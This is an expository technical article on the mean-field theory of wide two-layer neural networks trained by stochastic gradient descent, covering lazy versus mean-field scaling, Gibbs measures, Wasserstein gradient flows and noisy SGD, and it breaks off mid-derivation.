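# Mean-field limits of stochastic gradient descent and the convergence of neuron parameters to a Gibbs measure

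## Wide networks, stochastic gradient descent and Gibbs measures

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, and training is the search for parameter values that fit its outputs to a set of data. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the parameters in many small steps, using only a few examples in each. When a network has a single, very wide hidden layer, a probability distribution over the parameters of one neuron describes the whole training process well. Physicists call this kind of description, in which each of many particles responds to the average of all the others, a mean-field limit. With Gaussian noise and weight decay added to SGD, the distribution converges, under certain conditions, to a Gibbs measure, the probability distribution that statistical physics uses for a system at a fixed temperature.

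### The network and its training

The standard model comes from Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*. An input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, and the network answers with the average of $N$ neurons:

$$\hat y(x;\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \sigma_*(x;\theta_i),\qquad \sigma_*(x;\theta_i)=a_i\,\sigma(\langle w_i,x\rangle+b_i).$$

Neuron $i$ has its own parameter vector $\theta_i=(a_i,b_i,w_i)$ in $\mathbb R^D$, here with $D=d+2$. It sums the inputs with weights $w_i$, adds an offset $b_i$, applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$ (the activation), and multiplies the result by an output weight $a_i$. The width $N$ is the number of neurons.

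Data arrive as pairs $(x,y)$ of an input and its correct answer. The risk is the expected squared error, $R_N(\theta)=\mathbb E[(y-\hat y(x;\theta))^2]$. If the expectation runs over fresh data, $R_N$ measures how well the network predicts; if it runs over a fixed training set, $R_N$ is the training error. Weight decay adds a penalty on large parameters, which gives the regularised risk

$$G_N(\theta)=\tfrac12R_N(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N\|\theta_i\|^2 .$$

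At each step SGD draws a minibatch of $B$ examples and moves every neuron a little way downhill on the error for that minibatch:

$$\theta_i^{k+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_i^k+\frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\bigl(y_b-\hat y(x_b;\theta^k)\bigr)\nabla_{\theta_i}\sigma_*(x_b;\theta_i^k).$$

The first term, called weight decay, shrinks the parameters slightly. The second multiplies the network's error on an example by the sensitivity of neuron $i$ to its own parameters. Mei and colleagues use one example per step and never reuse it, and their step size is half of the $\eta$ above. Each neuron contributes a share $1/N$ to the output, so the gradient of $G_N$ with respect to $\theta_i$ is of order $1/N$. The update cancels this factor by multiplying the gradient by $N$, so that neurons move at a speed that does not depend on the width.

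The gradient of a random minibatch is right on average but wrong in any single step. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) gives a small-step approximation in which the variance of the resulting noise is proportional to $\eta/B$. Unlike Gaussian noise added by hand, this noise depends on the data and the current parameters, and whether it can have the same effect is a separate question.

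Nothing in the formula for $\hat y$ depends on which neuron has which number. Swap neurons 3 and 17 and the sum is the same. The update respects the swap too: relabel the neurons before a step, or take the step and relabel afterwards, and the result is identical. A network with 100 distinct neurons therefore has $100!$, or about $10^{158}$, parameter lists that all compute the same function. The object that survives relabelling is the empirical distribution

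$$\hat\rho^{(N)}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\delta_{\theta_i},$$

which places a mass of $1/N$ at each neuron's position in $\mathbb R^D$. It is a histogram of the neurons without their names. The output is an average over it, $\hat y(x)=\int\sigma_*(x;\theta)\,\hat\rho^{(N)}(d\theta)$, and the same formula makes sense for any probability distribution $\rho$, including a smooth one that no finite network can realise. The function does not determine the distribution, though. With the activation $\sigma(t)=\max(t,0)$, known as ReLU, doubling $w_i$ and $b_i$ while halving $a_i$ moves the neuron and leaves the output as it was.

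### Why the factor is 1/N

The factor in front of the sum determines what kind of learning takes place as the width $N$ grows, though at a fixed width it is nearly a matter of convenience. The common alternative to $1/N$ is $1/\sqrt N$. Suppose each neuron moves a distance $\delta$ in a direction that reduces the loss. The output then changes by about $N\delta$ times the prefactor. To change the output by an amount of order one, a network with prefactor $1/N$ needs $\delta$ of order one, while a network with prefactor $1/\sqrt N$ needs only $\delta$ of order $1/\sqrt N$. At a width of 10,000, each neuron moves about 1 in the first case and about 0.01 in the second.

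Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, made this count precise. They compare how fast the loss falls with how fast the network's derivative in its parameters changes. When the loss falls much faster, the network behaves throughout training like its own linear approximation around the starting point, and they call this lazy training. For a two-layer network with prefactor $\alpha(N)$, and neurons whose random initial outputs average to zero, the quantity that measures departure from laziness is at most of order

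$$N^{-1/2}+\frac{1}{N\alpha(N)} .$$

When $\alpha=1/\sqrt N$, both terms vanish as $N$ grows, so training is necessarily lazy, but when $\alpha=1/N$, the second term stays at one and the neuron parameters can move appreciably from their initial values.

A lazy network is a kernel method, meaning that it predicts from a measure of similarity between inputs. The similarity here is the neural tangent kernel, $K(x,x')=\langle\nabla_\theta \hat y_0(x),\nabla_\theta \hat y_0(x')\rangle$, where $\hat y_0$ is the network at initialisation. Let $\mathbf y$ be the vector of targets for the training inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, and let $H_{ij}=K(x_i,x_j)$ and $h(z)_i=K(x_i,z)$ for a new input $z$. If the network's output starts at zero, gradient descent without weight decay on the linearised network converges to the prediction $h(z)^{\mathsf T}H^{-1}\mathbf y$ at $z$, assuming $H$ is invertible. The similarities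 are fixed at initialisation, so training changes how the features from the random initial neurons are combined but not the features themselves.

This restriction is real but easy to overstate. Each neuron hardly moves, yet *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) points out that the many tiny moves together have an effect large enough for kernel regression to fit complicated functions exactly. Performance on new data does suffer, at least in the experiments of Chizat and colleagues. They trained two-layer networks to imitate a network of three neurons on inputs with 100 dimensions. As the width grew, the test error stayed close to zero with the prefactor $1/N$, while networks with $1/\sqrt N$ generalised poorly. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a widened convolutional network called VGG-11 classified 89.7% of test images correctly after ordinary training and 61.7% when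 linearised. But the linearised network reached only 61.0% on its own training images, so much of the gap reflects a linear problem that gradient descent solves badly. These were also deep networks, for which the two-layer count above is only a guide.

The two scalings are ends of a range. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2019), in *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks*, put a factor $\alpha/N$ before the sum and, after adjusting the unit of time, found that the distribution of neurons changes at a rate of order $1/\alpha$. When the output weights stay fixed, their bound on the error of the kernel description grows like $t^2/\alpha$ with training time $t$, so a network can start out as a kernel method and depart from it later. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, reaches a similar picture by counting constraints in a three-layer linear network. Requiring that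 training be stable and that every layer contribute leaves one free choice, the size of the changes in the hidden layers. The largest workable choice is called μP, and for one hidden layer it coincides with the mean-field scaling. From here on the prefactor is $1/N$.

### Gibbs measures, entropy and relative entropy

Let $f$ be a function on $\mathbb R^D$, thought of as an energy or as the height of a landscape. The Gibbs measure for $f$ has the density

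$$\pi(\theta)=\frac1Z\,e^{-\beta f(\theta)},\qquad Z=\int e^{-\beta f(\theta)}\,d\theta .$$

The number $\beta>0$ is the inverse temperature. If the values of $f$ at two points differ by $\Delta>0$, the density at the point with the lower value is $e^{\beta\Delta}$ times the density at the other. This preference for low values is strong when $\beta$ is large (a cold system) and weak when $\beta$ is small. The partition function $Z$ makes the total probability one, so it must be finite. Weight decay ensures this. If $f$ is a nonnegative loss plus $\tfrac\lambda2\|\theta\|^2$, then $Z$ is at most $(2\pi/\beta\lambda)^{D/2}$. With a bounded loss alone, $Z$ would be infinite and the Gibbs measure undefined.

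Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is: $\mathrm{Ent}(\rho)=-\int\rho\log\rho$. A uniform distribution on an interval of length $\ell$ has entropy $\log \ell$, so doubling the interval always adds $\log 2$. Relative entropy measures how far $\rho$ is from a reference distribution $\pi$:

$$\mathcal H(\rho\,|\,\pi)=\int\rho\log\frac{\rho}{\pi}.$$

It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree. It is not symmetric, so it is not a distance in the usual sense.

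These quantities meet in the free energy, the average height minus the entropy divided by $\beta$. Since $\log\pi=-\beta f-\log Z$, one line of algebra gives

$$\int f\rho-\frac1\beta\mathrm{Ent}(\rho)=\frac1\beta\,\mathcal H(\rho\,|\,\pi)-\frac1\beta\log Z .$$

Only the relative entropy on the right depends on $\rho$, so the free energy is smallest exactly when $\rho=\pi$. *Random Surfaces*, a mathematical study of models from statistical physics, states as a lemma that a measure is Gibbs if and only if its free energy is minimal. The Gibbs measure is the best compromise between low average energy and high entropy, and $\beta$ determines their relative weight.

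### One particle in a fixed landscape

Langevin dynamics is a random motion that produces this compromise. A particle at $X_t$ drifts downhill on $f$ while noise shakes it:

$$dX_t=-\nabla f(X_t)\,dt+\sqrt{2/\beta}\;dB_t ,$$

where $B_t$ is Brownian motion. Over a short time $\tau$ the particle moves by $-\tau\nabla f$ plus a Gaussian kick with variance $2\tau/\beta$ in each coordinate. On a computer one takes $\tau$ to be a step size $\eta$ and replaces the exact gradient with a minibatch estimate. The result is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, the algorithm that Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky (2017), in *Non-Convex Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, analysed.

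A single path is erratic, but the probability density $\rho_t$ of the particle's position obeys a deterministic equation, the Fokker–Planck equation:

$$\partial_t\rho_t=\nabla\cdot(\rho_t\nabla f)+\frac1\beta\Delta\rho_t=\nabla\cdot\Bigl(\rho_t\nabla f+\frac1\beta\nabla\rho_t\Bigr).$$

Yao and Zhang (2026), in *The Geometry Behind Diffusion and Flow Matching*, derive it and rewrite it, as on the right, as a statement that probability moves from place to place without appearing or vanishing. The bracket is the flow of probability with its sign reversed. To test the Gibbs measure, substitute $\pi=e^{-\beta f}/Z$. The chain rule gives $\nabla\pi=-\beta\pi\nabla f$, hence

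$$\pi\nabla f+\frac1\beta\nabla\pi=\pi\nabla f-\pi\nabla f=0 .$$

So $\partial_t\pi=0$, and a particle that starts with law $\pi$ has law $\pi$ at all later times. The calculation also shows that the probability flow is zero everywhere, because downhill drift and outward diffusion cancel at each point. This is stronger than stationarity, which requires only that the flow have zero divergence and so allows probability to keep circulating.

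The stationarity of $\pi$ does not guarantee that the distribution of a particle starting elsewhere will approach $\pi$. Raginsky and colleagues obtain exponentially fast convergence when the gradient of $f$ changes at a bounded rate and $f$ pulls the particle back from far away, meaning that $\langle\theta,\nabla f(\theta)\rangle\ge m\|\theta\|^2-b$ for some $m>0$ and $b\ge0$. Weight decay supplies this pull whenever the rest of $f$ has a bounded gradient. They also show that the average value of $f$ under the Gibbs measure exceeds its minimum by at most order $D\log(\beta+1)/\beta$. "Large $\beta$" therefore means large compared with the dimension, which is a demanding condition if the particle represents a whole network with millions of parameters.

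A double well shows what $\beta$ does at moderate values. Let the particle live on a stretch of line of length 7. A narrow well of width 1 has height 0, a wide well of width 5 has height 1, and between them stands a barrier of width 1 and height 3. (The bottoms are flat and the walls nearly vertical, so each region's weight is just its width times $e^{-\beta\cdot\text{height}}$.)

| $\beta$ | Narrow, deep well | Wide, shallow well | Barrier |
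|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.5% | 71.3% | 5.2% |
| 1 | 34.6% | 63.7% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 59.6% | 40.3% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 96.7% | 3.3% | under 0.0001% |

At $\beta=1$ the particle spends most of its time in the shallower well because that well is wider. It is equally likely to be in either well when $5e^{-\beta}=1$, which happens at $\beta=\log5\approx1.61$, and for larger $\beta$ it spends more time in the deeper one. The free energy is $1-(\log5)/\beta$ for a particle spread evenly over the wide well and 0 for one in the narrow well, so the two free energies are equal at the same $\beta$.

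The table describes the end state but doesn't show how long the particle takes to reach it. For noise of this kind, the typical time to leave a well grows roughly like $e^{\beta h}$, where $h$ is the height the particle must climb. From the bottom of the deep well $h=3$, so going from $\beta=1$ to $\beta=5$ lengthens the wait by a factor of about $e^{12}$, or 160,000. In the end state, a cold particle is most likely to be in the deep well, but it may take extremely long to get there.

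### From one particle to many neurons

A neuron under SGD with added noise behaves much like this particle. Its position $\theta_i$ in $\mathbb R^D$ drifts downhill and receives random kicks. But the neuron has no landscape of its own, because the error $y-\hat y$ in its update contains the output of every other neuron, and the expanded squared loss contains a product for every pair of neurons. The loss would define a fixed landscape for one neuron if all the others were held still, but because they also move, that landscape shifts at every step.

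We can treat the whole network as a single particle in $ND$ dimensions, with $f=N G_N$. The theory above then applies directly, and *Equivalence between N-particle log-Sobolev inequalities and non-linear Łojasiewicz inequalities* (2026) uses the corresponding identity for $N$ interacting particles, that their free energy is, up to a constant, their relative entropy to a joint Gibbs measure. But with 1,000 neurons of 100 parameters each, that measure is defined on a 100,000-dimensional space, and we cannot read the distribution of a typical neuron's parameters from its formula. *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics and Energy Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020) works in $\mathbb R^D$ instead and lets the energy depend on the distribution of the particles. We then need to find what replaces $f$ for one neuron when all the neurons share one loss.

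## From SGD steps to an equation for the distribution of neurons

Mei and colleagues expand the squared error into terms for single neurons and terms for pairs of neurons. From these terms they obtain an equation for the distribution of neurons that does not depend on the network's width.

### A potential and a pair interaction

Written out, the risk is

$$R_N(\theta)=R_\#+\frac2N\sum_{i=1}^N V(\theta_i)+\frac1{N^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^N U(\theta_i,\theta_j),$$

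where $R_\#=\mathbb E[y^2]$ is the risk of a network that always outputs zero, and

$$V(\theta)=-\mathbb E[y\,\sigma_*(x;\theta)],\qquad U(\theta,\theta')=\mathbb E[\sigma_*(x;\theta)\,\sigma_*(x;\theta')].$$

The potential $V$ is low for a neuron whose output agrees with the targets, and the pair interaction $U$ is high for two neurons with similar outputs. If we treat neurons as particles, $V$ pulls them toward parameters that fit the targets and $U$ pushes neurons with similar outputs apart.

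Both sums are averages over the empirical distribution of the neurons, so the same expression defines a risk for any distribution $\rho$:

$$R(\rho)=R_\#+2\int V\,d\rho+\iint U(\theta,\theta')\,\rho(d\theta)\,\rho(d\theta').$$

The lowest risk that $N$ neurons can reach is within $K/N$ of the infimum of $R(\rho)$, where $K$ bounds the average of $U(\theta,\theta)$ under a minimiser $\rho_*$. This is because, if we draw $N$ neurons independently from $\rho_*$, every term of the risk has the same expected value as its counterpart in $R(\rho_*)$, except the diagonal terms $U(\theta_i,\theta_i)$, which make up only $N$ of the $N^2$ pairwise terms.

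The landscape of a single neuron comes from asking how the regularised risk $G(\rho)=\tfrac12R(\rho)+\tfrac\lambda2\int\|\theta\|^2d\rho$ changes when a little mass appears at $\theta$. Up to a constant, the rate of change is the neuron potential

$$\Psi(\theta;\rho)=V(\theta)+\int U(\theta,\theta')\,\rho(d\theta')+\frac\lambda2\|\theta\|^2 .$$

Without weight decay, $\Psi(\theta;\rho)=-\mathbb E[(y-\hat y_\rho(x))\,\sigma_*(x;\theta)]$, where $\hat y_\rho$ is the output of the network that $\rho$ describes. $\Psi$ is low at $\theta$ if a neuron with those parameters would correct errors that the rest of the network still makes, and it becomes flatter as a function of $\theta$ as the errors shrink.

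### The limit equation

Plain SGD has no added noise, and for simplicity set $\lambda=0$ and use one example per step. Averaged over the random example, with the current parameters held fixed, one step moves neuron $i$ by

$$\eta\,\mathbb E\bigl[(y-\hat y(x;\theta^k))\nabla_{\theta_i}\sigma_*(x;\theta_i^k)\bigr]=-\eta\,\nabla\Psi(\theta_i^k;\hat\rho_k^{(N)}),$$

where $\hat\rho_k^{(N)}$ is the empirical distribution after $k$ steps. So each neuron on average takes a gradient step in its own potential, and it feels the other neurons only through their distribution.

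Now measure time as $t=k\eta$, and let the width grow and the step size shrink. If the randomness averages out, a neuron follows $\dot\theta_t=-\nabla\Psi(\theta_t;\rho_t)$, where $\rho_t$ is the distribution of all the neurons at time $t$. For any smooth function $\varphi$ that vanishes far away, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\int\varphi\,d\rho_t=-\int\nabla\varphi\cdot\nabla\Psi(\theta;\rho_t)\,\rho_t(d\theta),$$

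and integration by parts turns this into a transport equation:

$$\partial_t\rho_t=\nabla\cdot\bigl(\rho_t\nabla\Psi(\theta;\rho_t)\bigr).$$

This is the Fokker–Planck equation without its diffusion term, and with a landscape that depends on $\rho_t$ instead of the fixed $f$. The equation is nonlinear because the velocity depends on the distribution it transports.

One case can be solved by hand. Let $x$ be a random variable with mean square one, let the target be $y=x$, and let each neuron output $\theta x$. Then $V(\theta)=-\theta$ and $U(\theta,\theta')=\theta\theta'$. If $m$ is the mean of $\rho$, the risk is $(1-m)^2$ and $\Psi(\theta;\rho)=-(1-m)\theta$. All neurons move at the same velocity $1-m$, so the distribution shifts without changing shape, and $1-m_t=(1-m_0)e^{-t}$. A standard normal distribution converges to a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, and a point mass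 at 0 converges to a point mass at 1, both of which have zero risk.

### Descent in Wasserstein distance

The transport equation is a gradient descent, but in a space of distributions, and the notion of distance there matters. The Wasserstein distance between $\rho$ and $\rho'$ is

$$W_2(\rho,\rho')=\Bigl(\inf_\gamma\int\|\theta-\theta'\|^2\,\gamma(d\theta,d\theta')\Bigr)^{1/2},$$

where $\gamma$ ranges over the plans for carrying the mass of $\rho$ to where $\rho'$ has it. It is the root-mean-square distance that mass travels under the cheapest plan. Shifting a whole point mass by 0.1 costs 0.1. Moving one per cent of it by 10 costs $\sqrt{0.01\times100}=1$, ten times as much, though 99% stays where it was.

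Suppose that in a short time $\tau$ each neuron at $\theta$ moves by $v(\theta)$. The squared Wasserstein distance travelled is $\int\|v\|^2d\rho$, and $G$ changes by about $\int\nabla\Psi\cdot v\,d\rho$. The choice $v=-\tau\nabla\Psi$ minimises the change in $G$ plus the squared distance divided by $2\tau$, and it is exactly the motion in the transport equation. In other words,

$$\rho_{t+\tau}\approx\arg\min_\rho\Bigl\{G(\rho)+\frac{1}{2\tau}W_2(\rho,\rho_t)^2\Bigr\}.$$

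The same velocity gives $\frac{d}{dt}G(\rho_t)=-\int\|\nabla\Psi(\theta;\rho_t)\|^2\rho_t(d\theta)$, so $G$ never rises, and without weight decay neither does the risk.

The convexity of $R(\rho)$ does not guarantee that training always succeeds. $R$ is convex because, for two distributions with difference $\nu=\rho_1-\rho_0$, the quadratic term $\iint U\,d\nu\,d\nu$ equals $\mathbb E[(\int\sigma_*(x;\theta)\,\nu(d\theta))^2]$, which cannot be negative. The risk would therefore never increase if one could gradually mix any starting distribution with a minimiser. But mixing removes mass in one place and creates it in another, while neurons move continuously, so training conserves mass locally. If the neurons occupy two separate regions and none crosses the gap, the fraction in each region stays constant, even where a transfer between the regions would reduce the risk.

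### How closely SGD follows the equation

Theorem 3 of Mei and colleagues measures the distance between actual SGD and the limit. It assumes that the neurons start as independent draws from $\rho_0$ and that each training example is fresh. The targets and the neuron outputs $\sigma_*$ must be bounded, and the gradient of $\sigma_*$ must have tails no heavier than Gaussian. The gradients of $V$ and $U$ must be bounded and change at a bounded rate. Then for any function $f$ that is at most 1 in size and in slope, and for all steps $k\le T/\eta$ at once,

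$$\Bigl|\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^Nf(\theta_i^k)-\int f\,d\rho_{k\eta}\Bigr|\le Ce^{CT}\sqrt{\max(1/N,\eta)}\,\Bigl[\sqrt{D+\log(N/\eta)}+z\Bigr]$$

with probability at least $1-e^{-z^2}$. The difference between $R_N(\theta^k)$ and $R(\rho_{k\eta})$ obeys the same bound. The constant $C$ depends on the bounds in the assumptions but not on $N$, $\eta$ or $T$.

Each factor has its source in the proof, which compares the real neurons with $N$ ideal ones. Ideal neuron $i$ starts at the same point as real neuron $i$ but moves in the potential $\Psi(\cdot;\rho_t)$ of the limit, so the ideal neurons never influence each other and stay independent. Real and ideal neurons drift apart for three reasons:

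- Random examples push the real neuron off course, by about $\sqrt{T\eta D}$ in total.
- A sample of $N$ neurons represents $\rho_t$ imperfectly, which shifts the force on each neuron by about $\sqrt{D/N}$.
- A gap that already exists puts the two neurons at places with different slopes, so it can feed its own growth. Gronwall's inequality, the standard tool for errors that compound in this way, supplies the factor $e^{CT}$.

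Since the real neurons stay close to independent ones, they are nearly independent themselves. Probabilists call this propagation of chaos.

With 100 parameters per neuron, $N=10^4$ and $\eta=10^{-4}$, the product of the two square roots is about 0.11, and with $N=10^6$ and $\eta=10^{-6}$ it is about 0.011. The bound's exponential factor grows with time, so keeping the same guarantee for one more unit of time requires about $e^{2C}$ times as many neurons and a step size smaller by the same factor. Mei and colleagues do not expect to improve this in general, because their assumptions allow unstable dynamics. Bounds that do not grow with time need further structure, such as added noise.

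In 2019 Mei and colleagues removed the dimension from the width requirement. For noiseless SGD, the width only has to be large compared with constants that describe the activation and the data, but the step size must still be well below $1/D$. They also allowed trainable output weights $a_i$, which the first theorem excludes because they make $\sigma_*$ unbounded.

Three other groups reached the same limit in 2018. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2022), in *Trainability and Accuracy of Artificial Neural Networks*, first posted as a preprint in 2018, expand the loss in the same way and treat the neurons explicitly as interacting particles. Their arguments are formal asymptotics, but they also cover finite width, where deviations from the limit are of order $N^{-1/2}$ and, under certain conditions, shrink to order $N^{-1}$ late in training. Justin Sirignano and Konstantinos Spiliopoulos derived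 the limit and its fluctuations for standard SGD. Descours, Guillin and colleagues (2024), in *Law of Large Numbers and Central Limit Theorem*, later found several key proofs in that work not fully satisfactory and supplied new ones. Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach studied where the limiting flow ends up.

### What becomes of the minibatch noise

The limit is deterministic although every step of SGD is random. One step moves a neuron by an amount of order $\eta$, part of it systematic and part random. Reaching time $t$ takes $t/\eta$ steps, over which the systematic parts add up to order $t$. The random parts have mean zero given the past, so their variances add, to order $(t/\eta)\,\eta^2=t\eta$, and their sum has typical size $\sqrt{t\eta}$. For $t=1$ and $\eta=10^{-4}$, ten thousand steps produce a drift of order 1 and a random displacement of order 0.01. Randomness remains in the limit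 only if the random part of each step is of order $\sqrt\eta$, which is the size of the noise added in noisy SGD.

This averaging happens over time, and width alone does not produce it. In the linear example, one step of SGD gives

$$1-m_{k+1}=(1-m_k)(1-\eta x_k^2),$$

and $N$ does not appear at all. If $x$ is standard normal, $\eta=0.01$ and $m_0=0$, then after 100 steps $1-m$ is about 0.36, give or take 14%, for ten neurons or ten billion. With $\eta=0.0001$ and 10,000 steps the spread falls to 1.4%. The noise stays because one example moves all the neurons together, so averaging over them cannot cancel it.

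Accounts of the subject often say that noise vanishes with width, because they usually tie the step size to the width. The update here includes a factor $N$, and without it a fixed learning rate amounts to $\eta\propto1/N$.

*Quantitative Propagation of Chaos for SGD in Wide Neural Networks* (De Bortoli, Durmus and colleagues, 2020) shows how the limit depends on the way the step size scales with the number of neurons. It studies a continuous-time model of SGD with, in the notation used here, $\eta=\gamma N^{-a}$ and $\gamma$ constant. When $a>0$, the limit is deterministic, and the mean squared error of approximating a fixed group of neurons by this limit is of order $N^{-a}/B+1/N$ for minibatches of $B$ examples. When $a=0$, the step size does not shrink as $N$ grows, and each neuron in the limit follows a diffusion whose noise depends on the data and on the current distribution. In experiments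 on MNIST handwritten digits, networks of a million neurons were trained with all weights starting at one fixed value. Seven runs with $a=0.25$ ended at the same value of a chosen weight, while seven runs with $a=0$ ended at different values. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy was half a percentage point to one point higher with $a=0$, for instance 57.7% against 56.7% at 50,000 neurons.

The $a=0$ diffusion gives every neuron its own independent Brownian motion, which does not match SGD. In SGD, two neurons that start at the same point receive the same update from each minibatch and never separate, whereas independent noise would separate them immediately. The MNIST test does not show whether the noise is independent or shared, because shared noise would also make separate runs end at different values.

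Gess, Gvalani and Konarovskyi (2022), in *Conservative SPDEs as fluctuating mean field limits of stochastic gradient descent*, keep the noise shared across neurons. They start from a small-step diffusion approximation of SGD and let the width go to infinity with the step size fixed. The limiting distribution of neurons is then random, so two runs with different data orders follow different paths even at infinite width. The expected squared Wasserstein distance from the deterministic path is at most of order $\eta+1/N$, so the two limits can be taken in either order. Gess, Kassing and Konarovskyi (2023), in *Stochastic Modified Flows, Mean-Field Limits and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, add that the usual diffusion approximation gives the correct law for one parameter path but not for several paths that share their data. Their limit gives the correct joint law and matches smooth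 statistics of a wide network's neuron distribution to order $\eta^2$.

If $\eta\propto1/N$, extra Gaussian noise can restore randomness. Descours and colleagues add noise of size $N^{-c}$ to every neuron at every step. For $c>1/2$, the limit is the noiseless transport equation, whatever the batch size. At $c=1/2$, the added noise is of order $\sqrt\eta$, and a diffusion term appears in the limit.

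Minibatch sampling still affects the deviations from the limit, which are of size $N^{-1/2}$. Descours and Lacour (2026), in *Fluctuations of Nonlinear Observables in Mean Field Neural Network Training*, give a formula for the covariance of such deviations in quantities like the network's prediction at a given input. One part of the covariance comes from the random initial neurons. The other is proportional to the average of $1/B$, so doubling a fixed batch size halves that part. These results require $c>3/4$, because at $c=3/4$ the spreading due to the added kicks, of order $N^{1-2c}$, becomes as large as the natural deviations. Descours and colleagues found an example at $c=3/4$ in which the variance of the predictions grows without bound over time.

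### Many resting points and no Gibbs measure

A distribution is a fixed point of the transport equation if and only if every neuron sits where the slope of its potential is zero:

$$\operatorname{supp}(\rho)\subseteq\{\theta:\nabla\Psi(\theta;\rho)=0\}.$$

A global minimiser of the risk satisfies a stronger condition, that every neuron is at a global minimum of $\Psi(\cdot;\rho)$. Many distributions meet the first condition but not the second, for instance when some neurons are at a local minimum that is not global. There may also be many global minimisers. In the linear example, every distribution with mean 1 is a global minimiser, and the initial distribution alone determines which one training reaches.

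This behaviour is unlike relaxation to a Gibbs measure, where the limit does not depend on the starting point and has a positive density everywhere. The transport equation has no term that favours spread-out distributions. Mei and colleagues show that when $V$ and $U$ are analytic, a minimiser of the risk either makes $\Psi$ constant or is supported on a set of zero volume, such as a few isolated points.

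Chizat and Bach studied homogeneous neurons, such as ReLU neurons, for which scaling the parameters multiplies the output by a power of the scaling factor. They proved that if the initial distribution covers the parameter space fully enough and the flow converges, its limit is a global minimiser. The convergence assumption is substantial, and in 2024 Descours and colleagues called convergence without noise a difficult open problem.

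### Two Gaussian clouds

Mei and colleagues tested the equation on a classification problem simple enough that they could solve the equation numerically. Inputs come from two Gaussian clouds with the same centre. Each coordinate has standard deviation $1+\Delta$ when $y=+1$ and $1-\Delta$ when $y=-1$, so the classes can be separated by the length of the input but not by a linear rule. Each neuron has only input weights $w$ and computes $\sigma(\langle w,x\rangle)$, where $\sigma$ is $-2.5$ below 0.5, 7.5 above 1.5, and linear in between.

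The problem looks the same from every direction, so a distribution of weights that starts out rotationally symmetric remains so. Only the distribution $\bar\rho$ of the length $r=\|w\|$ matters, and the equation reduces to one dimension. For very large $d$ the risk becomes

$$\tfrac12\Bigl(1-\int q_+\,d\bar\rho\Bigr)^2+\tfrac12\Bigl(1+\int q_-\,d\bar\rho\Bigr)^2,\qquad q_\pm(r)=\mathbb E\bigl[\sigma((1\pm\Delta)rZ)\bigr],$$

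with $Z$ standard normal. The two integrals are the network's outputs on the wide and the narrow cloud.

The main run used $d=40$, $N=800$ and $\Delta=0.8$, with initial weights of length about 0.8. Histograms of the 800 lengths after a thousand, four million and ten million steps lay close to the curves from the equation, even though the curves are for infinite dimension and width. The agreement is much closer than Theorem 3 guarantees. At these sizes, the product of square roots in its bound is about 0.27, and multiplying by the factor $Ce^{CT}$ with $T=20$ makes the bound too large to be useful.

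At $\Delta=0.2$ the neurons gathered near a single length, and the equation reproduced the risk well even when one point mass replaced the whole distribution. There is also a proof that, for this activation and large enough $d$, SGD comes within any chosen margin of the best risk with high probability, provided the initial lengths have a bounded density and the initial risk is below that of always predicting zero. The network needs a number of neurons proportional to $d$. The number of steps is also proportional to $d$, regardless of the number of neurons.

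A harder version had 320 input coordinates, only 60 of which distinguished the classes, and used ReLU neurons with trainable offsets and output weights. Theorem 3 does not cover such neurons, but the equation still tracked the risk, including long plateaus, up to about a million steps.

Mei and colleagues then constructed an example where gradient descent fails, by changing the activation so that it first falls, from $-2.5$ at 0 to $-4$ at 0.5, and then climbs to 7.5 at 1.5. A network with all its weights at zero outputs $-2.5$ for every input. Its risk is 7.25, much worse than the risk of 1 from always outputting zero. Its output is too low, but slightly larger weights make it even lower because they reach only the falling part of $\sigma$. Gradient descent therefore pushes small weights back to zero. A second theorem in the same paper makes this precise by showing that a point mass at $\theta_*$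 attracts all sufficiently close starting distributions if $\Psi(\cdot;\delta_{\theta_*})$ has zero slope and strictly positive curvature at $\theta_*$.

They ran SGD with $d=320$, $N=800$ and $\Delta=0.5$ from two starting points. Weights of initial length about 0.4 grew, and the network reached a small risk. Weights of initial length about 0.1 shrank almost to zero, and the network misclassified half of its inputs. The large-$d$ formula predicts this difference from the first step. The slope of the neuron potential in $r$ is about $-6.1$ at length 0.4, which makes the weights grow, and about $+3.7$ at length 0.1, which makes them shrink. The solution of the transport equation matched both runs, so the infinitely wide network also fails from the smaller starting point, and adding neurons would not help.

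## The Gibbs limit and the equation it satisfies

The transport equation for plain SGD has many stationary distributions, and the initial weights determine which one training reaches. Adding independent noise to each neuron's parameters at every step gives a limiting equation with a single stationary distribution, which has the Gibbs form.

### Noisy SGD and its diffusion equation

Noisy SGD is the earlier update with weight decay plus a Gaussian term:

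$$\theta_i^{k+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_i^k+\frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\bigl(y_b-\hat y(x_b;\theta^k)\bigr)\nabla_{\theta_i}\sigma_*(x_b;\theta_i^k)+\sqrt{\frac{2\eta}{\beta}}\;g_i^k .$$

The $g_i^k$ are standard normal vectors in $\mathbb R^D$, independent across neurons and steps. Over a time $t$, these noise terms add a total variance of $2t/\beta$ to each coordinate, whatever the step size, so unlike minibatch noise they do not vanish as $\eta\to0$.

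To find the equation for the distribution of neurons, take a smooth function $\varphi$ that vanishes far away and expand it to second order. For a neuron at $\theta$, the expected change of $\varphi$ in one step is

$$\eta\Bigl[-\nabla\varphi\cdot\nabla\Psi(\theta;\rho)+\frac1\beta\Delta\varphi\Bigr]$$

up to smaller terms. The Laplacian has the coefficient $1/\beta$ because the squared kick in a coordinate averages $2\eta/\beta$ and the Taylor series contributes a factor of one half. Averaging over the neurons, dividing by $\eta$ and integrating by parts gives

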